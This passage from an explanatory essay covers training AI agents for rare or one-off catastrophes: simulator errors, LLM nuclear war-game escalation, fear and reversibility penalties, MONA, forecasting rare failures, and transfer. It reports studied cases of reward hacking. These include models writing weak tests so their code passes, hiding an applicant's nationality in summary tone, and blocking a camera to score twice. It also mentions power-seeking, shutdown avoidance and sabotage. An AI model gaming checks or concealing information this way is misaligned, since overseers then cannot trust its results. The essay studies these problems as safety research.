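Training can make such mistakes more harmful because it reinforces any action that earns a high return in the simulator, even when the return comes only from an error. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all really worth 0, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average. With a million plans, it will be about 4.9. A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated value and its real value. The Road Runner agent exploited the same kind of error when it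 found a way to die that its automatic supervisor didn't detect.

Engineers can find and fix these errors when they can try the policy in reality, as Kaufmann and colleagues did. For a catastrophe, the data they need may not exist. They can check a driving simulator against millions of ordinary trips, but these provide little evidence about what happens in a flood. Two simulators might reproduce every recorded trip equally well, while one predicts that the car will float away in deep water and the other that it will keep its grip. The recorded trips can't show which simulator is right, so an engineer choosing between them is in the same position as the agent with two untried buttons.

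Engineers can often simulate a disaster by testing its parts separately. They can measure how much water a car displaces and how its tires grip a wet surface, then combine the results using laws of physics that hold in floods as well as on dry roads. But there are no comparable laws for how a government would respond to a nuclear attack.

### Winning a simulated nuclear crisis

In a war game, people or programs play the leaders of states in an invented conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War, in 21 games against each other and against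 copies of themselves.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference. A large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had intended.

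At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, once a final nuclear warning and once an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident turned it into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Whether the game had a deadline made a large difference to who won:

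| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.) Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of its games.

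Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling. He suggests that the models' training may make it hard for them to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also contribute, since a side that held back while the other escalated lost territory. Payne did not train the models on these games, so the results reflect tendencies they already had. Reinforcement learning on the games would strengthen whatever behavior won, which under these rules would often be escalation.

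Whether this would be a good lesson depends on a number nobody knows. Suppose that escalating gains 1 if the other side backs down and loses 100 if it leads to war, while conceding gives 0. If escalation leads to war with probability w, its expected value is

$$(1-w) - 100w = 1 - 101w$$

Training in simulation fits the policy to the designer's assumption about w. If the designer sets w at 0.5%, escalating is worth about 0.5 in the simulation, and training will make it more likely. At 2%, escalating is worth about −1, and training will make it less likely.

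We can't tell from history which figure is closer. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only 80 years and have never been used in a crisis between great powers. Suppose historians counted 30 such crises. By the rule of three, the chance of nuclear war per crisis could still be as high as about 10%, even if all 30 were alike and independent, which they were not. Payne also suspects survivorship bias, because people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

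One objection to the study is that its Cold War setting might lead models to repeat patterns from books about the period. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, so the setting alone did not determine what they did. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that any of them behaved as a real government would.

Such games are also harder to use for practice because different models play them differently. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against a copy of itself without either side using a nuclear weapon. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. A policy would therefore learn different behavior depending on which kind of opponent it trained against, and a real adversary might not resemble any of them.

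Even a long record against the same opponent can mislead. In a game with a deadline at turn 20, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini noted that its opponent often failed to follow through on its threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, and an accident then escalated it to all-out war.

Payne believes that such simulations can be valuable if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Some calibration is possible. Payne cites a study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. But the experts knew that nobody would die, whereas Payne thinks that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev acted in the Cuban missile crisis. A model that matched the experts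 would therefore reproduce how people behave in war games, which may differ from how they behave in a real crisis.

A win in a simulated crisis shows that a policy can beat certain opponents under certain rules. It is evidence about a real crisis only if the rules and opponents were accurate in the respects that decided the game, and there is no real case to check them against. A loss can be more useful. If a plan fails because the other side makes a move the planners had not considered, they learn of a possibility that they can examine without trusting the rest of the game. People who know the real government involved can then consider whether it would make that move.

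## Rewarding warning signs and expert judgment in place of the outcome

A driving instructor marks a learner down for following the car ahead too closely, even if no crash results. A crash may never occur in a lesson, but tailgating often does, so the learner gets plenty of practice at avoiding it.

Engineers can train an agent in the same way, by rewarding or penalizing a proxy instead of the outcome that matters. This can greatly reduce the amount of training required. It takes at least about a million episodes for the signal from a one-in-a-million penalty to match the noise, but only about ten if the penalty is for tailgating that occurs in one episode out of ten.

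Training then reinforces following distance directly. Whether this prevents crashes depends on a link between distance and crashes that the agent never tests. People know this link from the physics of braking and from other drivers' accidents. It also has to hold for how the agent drives after training, which may differ from how those drivers drove.

### Penalizing the steps before a catastrophe

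Even an agent that has experienced a catastrophe can forget it, as some of Saunders and colleagues' Pong agents did. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network for its estimates. The network usually learns from a store of recent experiences. Once the agent reliably avoids a catastrophe, new experiences replace the old catastrophes in the store. The network keeps adjusting to ordinary situations, and its estimates for dangerous ones can drift until the agent returns to them. Keeping every experience only delays this, because catastrophes become a tiny share of the store. For example, 100 catastrophes among 100 million steps are one sample in a million.

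Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a game where a player on a hill moves left or right in small, slightly random steps. Each step's reward is the player's height, and just beyond the highest point is a cliff. The simple solution is to climb to a certain height and step back whenever the player goes past it. The agent soon learned a good policy, but with more training it switched to always moving right and fell off. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so nothing on the safe part of the hill discourages climbing higher.

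Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F(s) that situation s leads to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few situations as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It never discards the dangerous examples, and it trains the second network on equal numbers of both. Q-learning then adjusts its estimate toward

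$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the middle term is the estimated return from there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the hill game λ was 40, so a step that adds 0.01 to the reward but raises the predicted chance of a fall from 10% to 20% increases the penalty by 4.

With this penalty, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Results were mixed at first when agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Some survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the second network predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20.

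They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. In Asteroids it also reduced the number of deaths, but in Seaquest the death rate stayed about the same, perhaps because the agent was trading lives for points.

The penalty lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that the drop is at most λε when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous situation at most a fraction ε of the time. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the drop is at most 0.005. A racing drone that has to fly very close to the gates to win would not meet this condition.

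Intrinsic fear provides more training examples per catastrophe, since a radius of 20 turns one fall into 20 examples of danger. But the agent still has to experience some catastrophes, and the program has to recognize them afterward. If the first catastrophe destroys the learner, the store of dangerous examples stays empty unless engineers fill it with examples from other agents. Intrinsic fear also only discourages risky actions, whereas the human supervisor in Saunders and colleagues' experiments blocked them.

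### Recognizing what cannot be undone

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) present a way to find actions that an agent cannot undo. They take two moments from the same episode, shuffle them, and train a network to predict which came first. If one order is almost certain, something irreversible probably happened in between. For example, viewers can tell when a film of a shattering glass is played backward, but not when the film shows a swinging pendulum. Nobody has to label catastrophes, because the recording already contains the correct order.

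Suppose an action takes the agent from situation s to situation s′. Let φ be the probability that the agent later returns to s under its current policy, and let φ̄ be the probability that s comes after s′ when both appear in an episode. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\varphi \ge \frac{\varphi}{2}$$

An agent that always returned would visit both situations repeatedly, so each would come first about half the time. If the reverse order has a probability of 1%, the agent returns at most 2% of the time.

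However, the order of events also reflects the agent's habits. A robot that always cleans the kitchen before the bathroom produces a fixed order, although it could walk back. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the policy keeps changing and remains partly random. If every action always has a probability of at least ρ, and the agent can undo a step in K moves, then φ̄ is at least ρ^K/2. This bound becomes very weak when K is large. One push in their experiments takes 17 moves to undo, and for an agent choosing at random among four moves, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion.

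That push comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked spots. A box in the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable, and the agent cannot restart when this happens. Early in training, when it moves at random, it spends much of its time stuck. Grinsztajn and colleagues added a penalty for steps that seemed hard to reverse. The agent learned better than one without the penalty, and it learned to solve all 1,000 levels consistently. The network's estimates of reversibility were also highly accurate, despite the weak guarantee.

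A stricter version of the method rejects any action that seems too hard to reverse and picks another. With this filter, even an agent that chose its actions at random could balance a pole seemingly indefinitely, in episodes of up to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter had learned only from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average.

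In another test, the filter let an agent learn to reach a goal without ever stepping on the grass, which turns brown permanently when trampled. But the filter had learned from the walks of a random agent, which had presumably trampled some grass.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only moments within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer than the window. The paper also objects to using a single threshold everywhere, because engineers have to retune it for each environment.

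A more basic problem, which Moldovan and Abbeel's safety constraint shares, is that irreversible actions are not always bad. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo what it did, but only the first could have done its job without breaking anything. In Sokoban, too, an irreversible push may be the only way to finish a level. A filter can block such actions, while a penalty allows them if the reward is large enough.

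The opposite mistake is also possible. A network that observes only a hospital's power switch would rate turning it off as reversible, even though a patient on a ventilator may die before the power is turned back on.

### Counting the options an action closes off

A measure of whether the agent can get back to where it started treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, which measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach:

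$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here s is the current situation and s′ is a baseline situation, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, and |S| is the number of possible situations. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

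Suppose there are three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible situations. While all three are whole, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so d is 1/2. Breaking a second raises d to 3/4, and breaking the third raises it to 7/8. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so in this example d is still barely higher for a hundred broken vases than for ten.

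The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that must keep the starting state reachable takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline.

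Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then predicting what would follow in each case. In their grid worlds, this baseline worked with relative reachability and with a related measure called attainable utility.

Attainable utility measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), keeping the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves the ability to pursue the correct one, even if the designers do not know what it is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation produces cautious but effective behavior even when the other goals are randomly generated. This may be because some losses get in the way of almost any goal, as a broken leg does for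 a person.

Designers therefore don't have to list every possible disaster, but they must still decide how strong the penalty should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent is running and gives guarantees about the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but those guarantees are of little use if the first bad outcome prevents any further trials.

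These penalties also require an estimate of what the agent could still do after acting. A program can calculate this in a small grid world, but elsewhere the agent must already know which effects are permanent, such as breaking a vase.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

Nobody can calculate which options a peace treaty closes off, but an experienced diplomat may have an informed opinion. Engineers can use such opinions as a reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that does this, whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

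$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. Later consequences enter training only as predictions, so the overseer can reward or penalize a step before anyone finds out where it leads. The agent can also come to do better than the overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than making one.

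Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as tampering with an exam and then passing it. MONA gives the first step no credit for the later score.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the full problem. It scored high during training but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept aside. A model trained with MONA on the same feedback scored lower during training but wrote better programs.

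In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more skeptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

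The third experiment used a grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that in the released data the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

The overseer's approval in that experiment came from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained model. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. The agent may have needed more training, since these pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps and the original used about a million.

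The overseer must not base its approval on what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from each summary, the summaries again contained hidden information about the applicant's nationality. The overseer loses nothing by this restriction when training cannot include the outcome, but the restriction also rules out results that the overseer could have observed, such as whether a plan's early stages worked.

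MONA also limits how good the agent can become. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. They do not recommend the method for current systems, because they consider the risks too small to justify this limit on performance.

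It also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming model could still write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, and an agent could still earn approval by making a bad plan sound good.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's judgments in the grid world, MONA could still work if they let the agent plan several steps ahead. But experts facing an unprecedented event may all make the same mistake, which averaging their opinions would not remove. If every diplomat wrongly believes that a concession will calm the other side, training will reinforce the concession.

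### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Engineers can sometimes check part of a prediction against milder cases. In Bostrom's example, small meteors help people estimate the chance of a large one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to failures that may appear only after a language model has answered far more queries than its developers tested.

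A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a certain bad behavior its elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries may find no failures, even if some of those queries would produce a failure once in a hundred attempts. Measuring these probabilities therefore reveals differences in risk before any failure appears.

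They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1%. The left-hand side shrinks by a factor of 1.5, and the formula assumes it will do so again with every further tenfold increase:

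| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries designed to extract dangerous information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

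The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would do things like seek power or avoid being shut down, with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in practice.

Extreme-value theory partly supports the formula. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies here. But the theory does not specify how big a sample has to be, and ten data points may not be enough to show whether the pattern continues. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, whereas real attackers adapt their approach to the model.

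The smallest probabilities are difficult to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of how people use its models become less informative as behaviors get rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate such probabilities from fewer answers.

This works only if the test contains weaker signs of the same behavior. If a model would sabotage its developers only when it had a real chance of success, and no test query offers that chance, every measured probability could be zero, leaving no trend to extend.

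### When a near miss looks like a success

People who run airlines and power plants have long used near misses as warning signs, because disasters give them too few cases to learn from. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) point out in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* that a near miss is ambiguous. A near collision between two planes shows that a collision could have happened, but also that the pilots managed to avoid it.

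Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses tend to reassure people. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had skipped safety checks before launching a spacecraft. They rated the manager about as highly when only luck saved the mission from a fault as when the mission went smoothly, and much lower when it failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

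Much can depend on how people record the event. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a spacecraft's design is fragile.

| | Sound design | Fragile design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near miss per launch | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of a disaster per launch | 0.1% | 2% |

After a near miss, the probability that the design is fragile should rise from 10% to about 69%, and the chance of disaster on the next launch from about 0.3% to 1.4%. If the engineers record only that there was no disaster, the probability of a fragile design falls to 9.8%.

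The basic policy-gradient update has the same weakness. If a robot's wheel slips over the edge of the table and catches again, and the robot still reaches the pad and gets +1, the update makes the risky route more likely. Designers can prevent this by penalizing the slip, but they first have to decide that the robot recovered by luck and not skill, which requires knowing something about how falls happen.

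### How training can break the link

An accurate warning sign can stop being accurate once an agent learns to avoid it. Suppose a company wants fewer crashes from its self-driving vans. In its records, drivers who brake hard less often also crash less, so it subtracts one point from the vans' reward for every hard stop and one for every minute of delay. The table shows three ways of driving. The first three columns of figures are per 1,000 kilometers.

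| Way of driving | Hard stops | Minutes lost | Score | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows closely and brakes hard when necessary | 10 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| Keeps its distance | 2 | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| Follows closely and never brakes hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The records contain only the first two ways of driving, because no human driver refuses to brake for a pedestrian. Between them, fewer hard stops do mean fewer crashes. But training favors the way of driving with the highest score, which is the third, and it has by far the most crashes.

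If the agent drives this way for 10,000 kilometers during training, there is about an 82% chance that it will not crash. The company would then see a perfect score and no accidents. If crashes happened every day, the company would soon notice the mistake and change the penalty. It relied on hard braking as a warning sign because crashes were too rare to learn from, and for the same reason it may not find out that hard braking no longer predicts them.

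Training can exploit flaws in a proxy just as it exploits errors in a simulator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, covers several remedies, including limiting how far the policy can move from a trusted one. If the company penalized its vans for braking differently from careful human drivers, the third way of driving would lose its advantage. The survey adds that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable signal, so the company would also have to improve what it measures.

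For instance, the reward could also penalize short following distances. It would then be harder for the agent to find a way of driving that scores well on both measures and still causes crashes, but the longer it searches, the more likely it is to find one.

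## Transferring skills from repeated tasks to a one-off task

Researchers call it transfer when skill from tasks an agent has practiced carries over to a new task. For example, a driver who has practiced keeping a safe distance on a hundred roads will probably keep it on the next one too. Simulators and proxy signals also rely on transfer, because they train an agent on something close to the real event. If a task comes up only once and nobody has a simulator or a proxy for it, all of the agent's competence has to come from other tasks.

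### Where the competence comes from

Many one-off tasks consist mostly of familiar parts. An AI system that negotiates the end of a war has to read long documents, work out what the other side wants, draft clauses and notice when two of them conflict. It could have practiced all of this on thousands of business contracts. The combination would still be new, as would any part of the negotiation that has no counterpart in business.

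*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes a forecast about some philanthropists' new project to end respiratory infections. The blogger asked a forecasting system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system's answer described the project as novel, but it split the question into requirements that mostly had precedents. Cold vaccines have failed for 50 years, drug trials and approval take a long time, and few people are likely to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. The system estimated a 7% chance. Nobody can score the forecast until 2040, but it shows how experience with common problems can bear on a unique one.

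Language models also learn from other people's experience before any reinforcement learning. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including accident reports, court records and medical case histories. Training on a report of death cap poisoning changes the network's parameters, and a network that can predict how such a report continues has learned that the mushroom destroys the liver. Similarly, an agent can begin reinforcement learning with a low probability of deleting its only backup because its training text describes companies that deleted theirs. But text covers only what somebody noticed and wrote down, so it contains no first-hand account of a disaster that has never happened.

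An agent may still be able to reject a fatal action that no agent has ever taken by reasoning about cause and effect from ordinary facts. For example, before wiping a disk, it can work out that the disk holds both its training program and the only backup, so nobody could restore either afterward.

This requires a causal model, which predicts what an action would bring about. Knowing which events tend to occur together is not enough. Imagine a power plant with records for 10,000 days:

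| | Days | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, operators shut down | 90 | 9 |
| Fault, operators keep running | 10 | 5 |
| No fault, operators shut down | 10 | 0 |
| No fault, operators keep running | 9,890 | 0 |

Operators mostly press the shutdown button when something is already wrong, so accidents followed 9% of shutdowns but happened on only 0.05% of the other days. On days with a fault, shutting down cut the risk from 50% to 10%. An agent that went by only the first two figures would avoid the button.

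It is unclear how well current AI systems handle such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody can see what would have happened if the election had gone the other way. To score them, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

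### One life to finish the task

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, put the one-off task into formal terms as single-life reinforcement learning. The agent has data from a source environment, such as a building before an earthquake. It then gets one long trial in a target environment, such as the same building after it has collapsed. The possible situations, actions and rewards are the same, but the starting point or the effects of actions differ. The aim is to maximize

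$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{h}\gamma^t R(s_t)$$

over that single trial, where R(s_t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and h is the length of the trial. Nobody resets the environment or helps.

Chen and colleagues found that the obvious approach, continuing to train a policy from the source environment during the trial, often fails once the agent strays into unfamiliar situations. Its estimates of future reward are unreliable there, so it can drift for a long time. Resets had always brought it back during ordinary training, so it had never needed to return on its own.

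Their method, QWALE, gives the agent a bonus for getting back to situations it knows. A second network estimates the probability q(s) that situation s comes from the earlier data and not from the current trial, and the reward becomes

$$r'(s) = r(s) - \log\big(1-q(s)\big)$$

The bonus is 2.3 when q is 0.9 and about 0.1 when q is 0.1. QWALE trains the second network with more weight on earlier situations that had a high expected return. This weighting steers the agent toward places near the goal instead of toward any familiar place.

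Chen and colleagues ran each method ten times on four simulated tasks, with a limit of 200,000 steps:

| Task | What was new | Successes with continued training | Successes with QWALE | Median steps with QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a mug to a coaster | Starting position of the mug | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8,900 |
| Steer a point to a target | Strong side wind | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1,700 |
| Run with a simulated cheetah | Hurdles | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 68,900 |
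| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both open at once | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 59,300 |

A policy that simply imitated the earlier data did not complete the task in any of the four environments.

Earlier experience clearly helped, but the agent still learned by trial and error within its single life. The cheetah could run into a hurdle, update its policy and try again thousands of times. Chen and colleagues assume the agent can recover from any mistake. Their results therefore show that an agent can adapt during one long attempt, but provide little evidence about whether it would get an irreversible step right the first time.

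### Forecasting events that happen once

Forecasting comes closer to a true first attempt. Each election happens once, and a forecaster has to commit to a probability beforehand. There are also many thousands of past events to train on. The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score:

$$R = -(p-o)^2$$

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, on synthetic questions and resolved questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. On new questions, the model matched or beat leading models of the time such as OpenAI's o1. Its probabilities also became much better calibrated, meaning that events it rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. In simulated betting on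 the prediction market Polymarket, its forecasts earned a return of over 10%.

A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, and an overconfident forecast of 90% has an average of 0.25. But on any one question, the overconfident forecast scores better 70% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reduces this noise by scoring forecasts against prices on busy prediction markets. If the price implies 70%, the accurate forecast has no error and the overconfident one has a squared error of 0.04. The average gap between them is the same as before, but it no longer varies with the outcome. The paper reports better learning with this method, although the price is only a proxy for the true probability, and a model trained on it can learn the market's mistakes.

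Another difficulty is that a model can come across the answers to old questions during training instead of having to predict them. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a small model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions, but filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and search attempts per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, the model's error score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. That difference is probably too small to show which is better. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on a live stream of questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

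Tournaments on open questions also avoid the leak, and AI systems improved quickly in them during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were about as good as superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On September 5, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

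The human entrants in the cup were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup's horizon was only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The winning systems are mostly general language models with added research tools, so their success is not specifically evidence for reinforcement learning on outcomes.

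Developers let forecasting systems practice on past events. They give a system only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and run it again. If the system has no memory of the event, it can forecast it many times, even though the event occurred only once.

All this is good evidence that skill gained on many resolved events transfers to new ones. But forecasting is a forgiving test because a forecaster can recover from a bad miss. A forecast rarely affects the event, and scores are averaged over many questions.

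### Familiar kinds and new kinds

One question in the Metaculus Cup was how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost. The answer was unknown, but forecasters had decades of oil prices to study. A task is a new instance of a familiar kind if practice on earlier cases is a good guide to it, and a new kind of task if earlier cases don't exist or are misleading.

It can be hard to tell beforehand which kind a task is. Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. They usually start from how often something has happened and adjust slightly, which works well for most subjects but may fail for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time.

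Some experts see nothing wrong with the method. Advances in AI tend to happen together, so a string of bad forecasts may really be one large error. But if the method is at fault, there is no easy way to correct it. The institute's experts said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress makes it raise all its estimates about AI without really working out the implications.

AI agents have also progressed unevenly across different kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presents new tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some of the tasks required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse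 than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving at tasks whose results a program can check.

One would expect this pattern if practice matters and transfer is limited, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. But judgment tasks may be difficult for other reasons, so the results do not establish how far practiced skills transfer.

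Agents can succeed at very different rates on closely related tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Someone who predicted the other two rates from the first would have badly overestimated them.

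### Getting every step right

A success rate of 79% is useful when someone can check the work and repeat it. A one-off task may allow neither. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if any mistake is final. If it can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000. The chance of completing the task is then

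$$(1-0.01^2)^{100} \approx 0.99$$

To do as well without retries, the agent would have to make a hundred times fewer mistakes.

A retry helps only if the agent notices the mistake, can undo it and has a reasonable chance of succeeding the second time. If one mistake in ten cannot be undone, the chance of completing the task drops from 99% to about 90%. If the agent failed because it does not understand a step, it will probably fail again.

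METR's measurements of AI agents show how much harder reliability is to achieve than occasional success. METR records how long skilled people take to complete its tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these lengths measure a task's difficulty for people, since agents usually finish much faster.

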